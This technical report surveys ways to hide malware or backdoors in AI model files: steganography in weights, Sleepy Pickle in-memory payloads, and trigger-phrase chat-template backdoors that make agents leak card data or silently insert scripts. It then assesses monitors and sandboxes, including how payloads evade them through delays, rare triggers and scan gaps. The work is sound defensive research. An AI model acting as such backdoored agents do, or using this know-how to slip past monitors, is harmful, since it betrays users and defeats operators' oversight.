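*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports experiments that overwrote the lowest bits of all the weights in various layers. Every model tested had room for a significant amount of hidden data because it needed much less precision than its number format provided.

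*EvilModel* (2021) had already gone further by overwriting most of each chosen weight, keeping only enough to hold the number within a normal range. Wang, Liu and Cui put 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier and lost no more than 1% of its accuracy. They attribute the small loss to redundancy among the network's neurons, the units that make up its layers. The example probably makes the method look more effective than it is, since the network was very large for sorting small pictures into ten kinds of clothing.

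None of the antivirus engines on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged the altered model. For each of the eight malware samples used in the capacity tests, at least half of the engines had detected the original form.

Language models usually have weights of 16 bits or fewer, which leaves less room in each weight for hidden data. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, hid data in the order of the neurons instead. Neurons in a layer can change places without affecting the result, provided their connections move with them. A group of n neurons has n! possible orders, so choosing one can encode about log₂(n!) bits. Four neurons have 24 orders, enough for four bits. Each layer of Mistral 7B has 14,336 neurons that can be reordered this way, enough to hold about 22 KB. Over 32 layers, with a little extra space elsewhere, the model can hold 714 KB.

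Wood and Stringer filled that space with a harmless animated picture and recovered it exactly from a safetensors file. The altered model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 98.7% of positions. The differences came from rounding, because adding numbers in a different order with limited precision can slightly change the total. A common 8-bit compressed version of the same model agreed with the original 98.4% of the time, so users would be unlikely to notice the alteration.

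This result is consistent with safetensors' reputation for safety. A framework multiplies inputs by the weights and never runs the weights as instructions, so malware hidden there does nothing by itself. A second program has to read the weights, rebuild the malware and start it. Wang and colleagues assume this program is already on the victim's machine, while Wood and Stringer assume a small routine runs when the model loads, for example from a pickle or Python code shipped with the weights.

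The routine that rebuilds the malware from the model's weights may attract little attention, because it mostly does arithmetic on data that the process has already read. The monitor has a chance to detect the attack afterwards, if the routine writes a program to disk and starts it, or if the rebuilt malware opens a private key or contacts a server. Those actions look the same wherever the malware came from. Hiding the malware in the weights does remove one warning sign, because the routine doesn't need to download anything.

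Wood and Stringer conclude that defenders cannot rely on finding the hidden data, because an attacker with a secret key can make the order of the neurons look random. They instead recommend reshuffling the neurons of any untrusted model. On TinyLlama, a small language model, reshuffling made the hidden data unrecoverable in every trial of each older hiding method they tested. An earlier tool that moved only about 60% of a language model's weights left some of the data intact. However, defenders must adapt reshuffling to each new architecture, and they must first load the weights without running any attached code.

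According to Wood and Stringer, attackers have so far usually put their payloads in code or data separate from the weights. The trojan that Düzgün found in November 2026 fits this pattern, since its publisher stored it after the weights rather than inside them.

### Code that changes the model in memory

Sleepy Pickle, a technique that Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* introduced in 2024, attacks the model instead of the machine. The pickle file contains a working model and a payload. During loading, the payload changes some of the model's weights in memory or replaces its methods, so that the attacker's code handles every input and answer. Trail of Bits built three demonstrations:

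- The payload altered a small part of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, so that it gave dangerous medical advice. The payload checked the computer's time zone before deciding whether to act.
- The payload recorded the private text that users submitted. When someone later submitted a secret word, the model returned the stolen text as its answer.
- The payload added malicious links to a model's summaries of web pages.

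Trail of Bits did not publish system-call records, but the designs suggest that a monitor would see the process read a model file, as it would anyway, and later receive requests and return answers. Between these steps, the process writes to its own memory, which normally requires no system call. In the second demonstration, the stolen text leaves through the same service as every legitimate answer, so a list of approved network destinations would not stop it.

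A monitor might still detect one of these payloads by luck, for example if checking the time zone involves reading a system file that is not on MOAT's list for loading PyTorch models. But neither the altered weights nor the false answers would cause an alert. Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions from MOAT's threat model, so its perfect test scores are not evidence about this kind of attack.

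Comparing the downloaded file with an earlier copy would not help either, because the changes exist only in memory. Comparing the loaded weights with those from a trusted source would expose the altered weights in the first demonstration, but not the replaced methods in the other two. That comparison would also have to run outside the affected process, where the payload could not interfere with it.

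Preventing the payload from running is more promising. Trail of Bits recommends safetensors and trusted publishers, and dismisses both pickle scanners and restricted loaders as "ineffective defenses". That now seems too harsh on restricted loaders, because PyTorch's weights-only mode has had flaws but blocked every malicious file in the PickleBall collection.

Safe weights are not enough if the program also opens a pickle from another source. Trail of Bits points out that a malicious pickle need not contain a model, because it can corrupt one that the same program loads from elsewhere. The pickled training settings that accompany some modified versions of Llama 4 could carry this attack.

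### Poisoned chat templates

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a condition to the templates of GGUF models. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's own. Models learn to give such instructions high priority. The weights did not change, and without the phrase the template produced exactly the same text as the original.

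The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original and the poisoned template, and with and without the trigger phrase, to separate the effect of the attack from any effect of the phrase alone. For factual questions, they used 500 inputs in each of the four conditions. They also tested three models as agents on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for measuring attacks on AI agents.

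| Measure | Comparison without the active attack | Poisoned template and trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers, average of 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers containing the attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Answers containing the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers containing the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% |
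| Agent carries out the attacker's task, Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% |

The phrase alone and the poisoned template alone changed factual accuracy by only about 1.7 percentage points on average. In most of its failures, Qwen3-8B focused on the user's task or reached its output limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower score is not a sign of better protection.

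Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with only three of the 18 models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected from the design, because each engine fills in the template before the model starts work. The researchers put the trigger phrase in the test prompts, so the results measure what happens once the phrase appears and don't show how often real users would write it.

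As in the November campaigns, a monitor on the model server would record only ordinary inference. Even when an agent acts on the answer, the action may look normal. Fogel and colleagues tried the attack on two widely used agents:

- Browser Use operates a web browser. When a checkout form appeared, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase. This happened in all four trials that met the trigger condition and in none of the three that did not.
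- OpenHands writes software. After a developer used the trigger phrase, the agent added a link to an outside script to the web application it was building, and did not mention the change. In five trials without the phrase, the generated files were clean.

In the first case, a monitor on the agent's machine could record a connection to an unfamiliar address. But browsers connect to unfamiliar addresses constantly, and encryption would normally hide the card details from the monitor. In the second case, a monitor on the developer's machine would record only an agent editing a file it was supposed to edit. The theft happens later on a third machine, when someone opens the finished application and the browser runs the script, so even complete monitoring of the model server and the developer's computer could miss it.

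The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning. But a template, unlike model weights, is readable text, so an operator can compare it with the original publisher's version. Fogel and colleagues warn that many organisations customise templates for good reasons, so this comparison would also flag harmless changes. They found that about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. At five minutes each, reviewing all of them would take about 260 hours, and after that only new templates would need review.

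*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a template that inserts its malicious instruction into the system prompt whether or not a trigger is present. An operator who logs the full text the model receives could therefore find that instruction in any conversation. With the template by Fogel and colleagues, the log would contain nothing unusual until a user wrote the trigger phrase.

### Payloads that wait

A payload can also contain ordinary malicious code that waits for a particular input, date or machine. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of hidden malware, describes payloads in neural networks that activate when the model produces certain outputs. Wang and colleagues describe a related system called DeepLocker, which encrypts its payload and uses a model's output as the key. The model produces the right key only when it recognises the intended target. An analyst who does not know the target cannot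 trigger or read the payload.

Ali and Case acknowledge that their sandbox can miss such payloads. Nine out of ten ModelShield runs finished within 36 seconds, so a payload that waited one minute before acting would start after most of them had ended.

Rare inputs are harder to deal with than short delays. If a payload responds to a phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 real requests, a test with 300 realistic requests would have about a 3% chance of including it. A server that handles 10,000 requests a day would have a 63% chance of receiving the phrase on the first day. ModelShield's artificial inputs would probably do worse than realistic ones, because a random series of tokens is unlikely to form a particular phrase.

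Testers can make a sandbox more like the production machine by installing the same packages, adding decoy passwords, changing the clock and running the model for longer. Each measure helps only against a trigger condition the tester has thought of. The payload's own checks sometimes reveal it, for example if it reads system files to detect a virtual machine. Checking the date is much less conspicuous, because Linux programs can usually read the clock without a system call.

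Production monitoring is still running when a payload's trigger condition is met. But a process can read a private key and send it to another machine in a fraction of a second, before anyone sees the alert. The monitor's record is then mainly useful for limiting further damage and working out which keys to replace. If the payload affects only the model's answers, as in Sleepy Pickle, monitoring the machine for longer does not help.

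In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues knew of no published model that tried to evade runtime analysis. The models in the campaigns that Düzgün reported in November are a partial exception. Each relied on a delayed template change or a trigger phrase that a brief test could miss, although none checked for a monitor while loading.

### Combining static and runtime checks

Ali and Case, like Digregorio and colleagues, recommend using static and runtime methods together. The argument for combining them is strongest for dormant code, which a scanner can examine even if a test run never executes it.

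Ali and Case checked 10,000 public models and confirmed eight as malicious. Rejecting every model that either method flagged would have stopped all eight, along with at least 557 harmless ones. Rejecting only models that both methods flagged would have removed most of the false alarms but let through the three malicious models that ModelShield missed. When a scanner flags a model, it may be better to test the model for longer, with more packages installed and more varied inputs.

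Combining a scanner with a sandbox does not help when the same design defeats both. DeepLocker encrypts its payload, which hides it from a scanner, and the payload stays inactive in a sandbox because it depends on the target to run. A scanner may still find the decryption code, but that code can also have innocent uses.

Most current combinations of checks miss poisoned templates because the templates need neither a dangerous function nor an unusual system call. To detect them, an operator also has to check the template's text and, for agents, what the agent sends or changes.

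## Monitoring production AI nodes: placement, cost and response

Companies that sell monitoring products have written most of the public accounts of monitoring on production AI nodes. They describe what the monitors observe and report, but not how many malicious models the monitors caught or missed. An operator therefore has to choose a monitor largely from arguments about its design, and a central choice is where it runs.

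### On the host or on a separate processor

A host agent, such as Falco, Tetragon or Tracee, runs on the machine it monitors. It receives system calls as they happen, and some agents can block them. But it depends on the host's kernel, which an attacker might take over.

The alternative is a separate processor that reads the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA), bypassing the host's operating system. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) describes an early example, Copilot, which used an expansion card to read the host's kernel memory and showed the results on a second machine. A compromised kernel could not change what the card read.

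| | Host agent | Separate processor |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | System calls as they happen | The contents of memory at intervals |
| If an attacker controls the kernel | The attacker can stop it or give it false data | It keeps running, but the attacker can alter the records it reads |
| Can it block an action? | Yes, at some points | Not by reading memory alone |
| Main cost | Some of the host's processor time | Special hardware |

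Most payloads start without control of the kernel, so a host agent can usually record their first actions. A separate processor is more useful if the attack then takes over the host, as a later version of the autumn 2026 mining malware could attempt.

### How DOCA Argus works

DOCA Argus is NVIDIA's monitor for AI nodes. It runs on a BlueField data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it works as follows:

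1. Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel version and selects a matching map of kernel memory. The map shows where the kernel keeps its records of processes and how it lays them out.
2. It reads selected parts of the host's memory through DMA.
3. It translates the raw bytes into a description of processes, threads, open files and network connections.
4. It filters out routine activity and compares the rest with its rules. A match can produce an event, which is for information, or an alert, which someone should investigate.
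5. It waits for a time that the administrator has set, then scans again.

Argus is designed mainly for AI software in containers. Operators start many containers from one image, a fixed copy of the files the software needs, so these containers should behave in much the same way. Argus calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each program and library in use and compares it with the hash of the approved version. It can also check where a program started from and what arguments it received.

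| Alert | Severity | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse shell detected | High | A process takes its input from a remote network connection |
| Foreign binary executed | High | A program is not in the original image or differs from the original |
| Binary executed not as intended | High | An original program runs from an unexpected place or with unexpected arguments |
| Foreign library loaded | High | A library is not in the original image or differs from the original |
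| Process hidden | High | A process is in a hidden state |
| File content change | Medium | A process closes a file it had open for writing |
| Long-lasting connection | Low | A connection stays open beyond a set limit |

Starting a shell does not necessarily cause an alert. Argus records bash commands as information if the image includes bash, and it does not support other shells. An alert would require further signs, such as unexpected arguments or input from a remote connection.

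These rules suit some of the known attacks better than others. A cryptocurrency miner would fail the hash check even if the attacker had named it after a Linux system process. It would also run long enough for a scan to find it.

The credential stealer of November 2026 would be harder to detect. Its code ran inside Python, which would normally be part of the approved image. The hash alerts cover compiled programs and libraries, so they would probably not be triggered by a Python script or pickle that came with a model. Argus could record the files and connections the process opened, but mostly as informational events. Someone would have to write another rule to detect the theft.

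### NVIDIA's speed and accuracy claims

In 2025, NVIDIA's Ozery claimed in *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory* that Argus detects threats "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions". Agentless tools inspect a machine without installing software on it. NVIDIA repeated the figure in 2026 when comparing its DOCA security software with "software-only agentless approaches".

NVIDIA does not name the slower tool or say how long either one takes. A thousandfold improvement would mean a delay of 86 seconds if the slower tool took a day, or 0.06 seconds if it took a minute. The claim also includes no comparison with host agents.

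The best related measurement comes from *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025), a memory-reading system that a team of mostly NVIDIA researchers built on an older BlueField card. It detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work and could monitor tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host. These results support the claim that a separate card can read memory quickly, but they don't measure accuracy.

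NVIDIA's guide and announcements contain no detection or false-alarm rates for Argus. Ozery writes of "eliminating false positives", but some documented alerts describe ordinary behaviour. A model server may write to a log file or keep a connection open for hours. Administrators can turn off event types and adjust some limits, so the number of false alarms will depend on how they configure Argus.

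### Limits of reading memory

NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield* documents a memory-reading library whose setup tool Argus also uses. The kernel map changes whenever someone updates the kernel or installs a kernel module, and Argus can misinterpret the memory it reads if its map is out of date. App Shield cannot follow the five-level address tables that some machines use, so administrators have to turn them off.

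Argus can generate a new map automatically and reports an error if it finds no match. An operator should treat that error as a loss of monitoring. The same applies when Argus reports that it has reached its limit on processes, threads or open files, because it may not have examined the rest.

Even with a correct map, Argus may miss a process, because an attacker with kernel access can remove it from one of the kernel's lists while leaving it running. Argus has an alert for hidden processes, but NVIDIA's guide does not explain how it finds them. Attackers can still tamper with the memory that the BlueField card reads, even if, as NVIDIA says, they cannot tamper with the security policies it enforces.

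The card also becomes a sensitive target. Argus needs permission to read all of the host's memory, which can contain passwords and customer data. Anyone who took over the card could use the same access.

#### Events between scans

A monitor that takes periodic snapshots can miss anything that starts and ends between them. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) identifies this as a general weakness of such systems, because an attacker can remove the traces before the next snapshot.

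Suppose a monitor scans memory every T seconds, and a suspicious process starts at a random moment and runs for d seconds. If d is less than T, the chance that a scan includes the process is d/T. A shell that runs for 0.05 seconds has a 5% chance of appearing if the monitor scans once a second, and a 50% chance if it scans ten times a second. A shell that an attacker keeps open for ten minutes would appear in many scans.

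In *Runtime Memory Introspection for Behavioral System Monitoring Using DPUs*, Albanna, Choueiri and colleagues measured how long different App Shield functions take. Lists of processes and kernel modules were quick to read, but lists of libraries required a separate search through each process, which made them too slow for continuous monitoring. A monitor could therefore check for new processes more often than for new libraries. The researchers did not test whether their system could detect malware.

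Some actions leave traces that help a later scan detect them. Argus can read a counter that increases when a process replaces itself with another program, the number of bytes sent over an open connection, and the time and text of earlier bash commands. Many of these records disappear when the process or connection ends.

#### Encrypted memory

Cloud providers offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from the provider's staff. NVIDIA's protection for data on graphics processors depends on these machines. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), they are isolated from administrators, from the software that manages virtual machines, and from input and output devices. A BlueField card is an input and output device, so Argus should not be able to read the machines' memory in usable form.

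Nono and Kourai (2025), in *Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents*, address this by placing a small agent inside the confidential machine. The agent encrypts the requested memory and sends it to a monitor in another confidential machine. To protect the agent, the researchers put the monitored software in one of two places:

- In a container, with the agent in the kernel outside it. This barely slows the software, but the agent is vulnerable if an attacker takes over the kernel.
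- In an inner virtual machine, with the agent in the layer that manages it. This gives better protection but slows disk and network access.

An operator who needs encrypted memory therefore loses some of the advantage of monitoring from outside, because the agent is again on the same machine as the payload, although behind an extra barrier.

### Measured costs

The most detailed timings are for testing models before use. Ali and Case measured how long ModelShield and other tools took to test each model, excluding download time.

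| Tool | Median time | 90% of models finished within |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 12.3 seconds | 35.5 seconds |
| DynaHug | 3.5 seconds | 20.0 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 2.5 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| ModelScan | 2.3 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| PickleScan | 0.07 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Fickling | 0.06 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

ModelShield takes longest because it loads and runs each model. Comparing the recorded events with the attack patterns takes a median of only 0.16 seconds. Fickling's time may be misleadingly short because the tool could not read many PyTorch archives in the accuracy test.

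At an average of 17.8 seconds per model, one copy of ModelShield could test about 4,850 models a day. It could have tested the 105,000 Hugging Face models in the first scan in about 22 days. Testing one model from each of the site's 3.27 million public repositories would take it almost two years, so a hub would need many copies. A company that adopts 200 models a year would need about an hour of testing a year.

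These times do not show how much ModelShield would slow a production server, because they include loading and running the model. Digregorio and colleagues measured the extra time separately for RE-MOAT, on a laptop without using a graphics processor. Preparing the framework added 0.13 to 2.27 seconds, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added 0.001 to 3.22 seconds.

The delay that tracing added during loading grew roughly in line with file size. A framework reads a large file in many pieces, and each read can require a system call that RE-MOAT has to check. At one megabyte per read, for example, a 1 GB file would need about 1,000 reads and a 10 GB file about 10,000. The delay was still a smaller share of total loading time for large models, because they took much longer to load even without tracing.

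Inference makes few system calls, so the overhead of monitoring it barely depended on model size. This is encouraging for servers that load a model once and use it for weeks. But a server also makes system calls to receive requests, send answers, write logs and, if it has graphics processors, communicate with their driver. The laptop test does not show how much overhead monitoring all these calls would add.

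Digregorio and colleagues do not measure how much time eBPF would save over ptrace, and Ali and Case do not report eBPF's overhead separately. The limits that Falco's users reported concern lost events, not server slowdown.

Operators can measure a monitor's overhead on their own machines by replaying the same requests with it on and off. They should compare the slowest responses as well as the average, because a burst of events may delay only a few users. They should also count lost events, since a monitor that discards much of its data could appear to have low overhead.

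### Responding to an alarm

| Response | What it can stop | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing until someone acts | Staff time |
| Block the call | The suspicious action itself | A model may fail to load or answer |
| Kill the process | Anything that process would do next | The server loses its current requests and has to reload the model |
| Isolate the node | Communication with other machines | Every service on the node goes offline |

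RE-MOAT only logs unexpected actions, although its design also allows it to halt the model. Tetragon can block a call or kill a process itself, but a monitor that only reads memory needs another component to do so.

The network card can provide some of that help. Orenbach and colleagues showed that BlueGuard could cut an infected machine off from the network. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Factory* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which Argus sends alerts to the company's Cortex platform, which can isolate the node automatically. The company gives no figures for how often this has stopped an attack or interrupted a harmless service.

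NVIDIA also offers a way for the card to block file access. Its DOCA Vault software makes network storage look like a local drive, so that each request passes through BlueField. Vault uses information from Argus to identify the process making the request and can refuse it before it reaches the data. This could protect customer records on network storage, but probably not a private key on the host's own disk, because reading that file would not involve the card.

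Of the four responses, only blocking prevents the action that triggered the alarm. Killing the process may come too late to stop a quick theft, and it destroys the process's memory, which investigators might need. Isolating the node preserves that evidence and stops further theft, but it affects every user of the node.

If a server handles 20 requests a second and takes five minutes to reload its model, a false alarm that kills the process could affect 6,000 requests unless other servers take over. With 100 such servers and one false alarm per server each month, this would happen about three times a day. Having staff read the same alarms instead, at 15 minutes each, would take less than an hour of staff time a day. A false alarm could do more harm during training, because killing one process may halt a job spread across many nodes and lose all work since the last save.

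Real attacks should be rare on servers that load only screened models, so most alarms may be false. Automatic responses therefore suit only actions that the server never needs. For example, an operator might block the model's process from starting another program, but only send an alert when the process reads an unfamiliar file. Isolating the server makes more sense when there are several signs of an attack, such as an unapproved program that also contacts an unknown address.

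### An example deployment

Suppose a company wants to serve a language model from Hugging Face on a Linux node with graphics processors. It could combine the defences as follows:

1. **Static scan.** The company downloads one fixed version, records its fingerprint and scans every file. It also compares the chat template with the original publisher's. Palo Alto Networks recommends making a scan an automatic condition for moving a model into production, so that nobody can skip it.
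2. **Restricted loading.** The company prefers safetensors and uses PyTorch's weights-only mode for any pickle file. It leaves trust_remote_code off. If the model needs custom code, someone reviews the code and stores the approved copy with the weights.
3. **Sandbox run.** A monitor records what happens while the model loads and answers varied questions. The sandbox has the same packages as the production node, but decoy passwords. Since the company tests few models, it can run each one for hours.
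4. **Limited network access.** The production node gets the approved files from an internal store. It can connect only to that store and to the service that passes on users' requests. A firewall outside the host applies these rules, so a payload that takes over the host cannot change them.
5. **Production monitoring.** A host agent blocks the model's process from starting other programs and reports unusual file access. If the node has a suitable BlueField card, Argus looks for unapproved programs and hidden processes. Both send their alerts to another machine.

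The network limits also make the monitor's alerts easier to interpret. A connection to Hugging Face, which could pass as routine in the credential-stealing campaign, would be suspicious on a server that uses only an internal store.

The table shows how these measures would probably affect four attacks. Its entries are inferred from the attacks and defences described so far, not from a test of the full setup.

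| Attack | Before deployment | On the production node |
|---|---|---|
| Credential stealer in the publisher's Python code | Restricted loading stops the code from running | The firewall would block the upload, and the host agent could report the file reads |
| Cryptocurrency miner in the publisher's Python code | Restricted loading stops the code from running | The host agent would block the new program, and the firewall would block the mining service |
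| Payload that exploits an unknown loader flaw and waits for a rare request | The scan and sandbox may both miss it | The firewall would block direct theft, and the host agent might report the attempt |
| Poisoned chat template | Comparison with the original template would find it | The firewall and monitors would probably miss harmful answers |

The waiting payload is the best reason to keep a monitor on the production node. If the payload reads a private key and tries to send it to an outside server, the firewall refuses the connection and the host agent can report both the read and the attempted connection. The company then has time to investigate before deciding whether to take the node offline.
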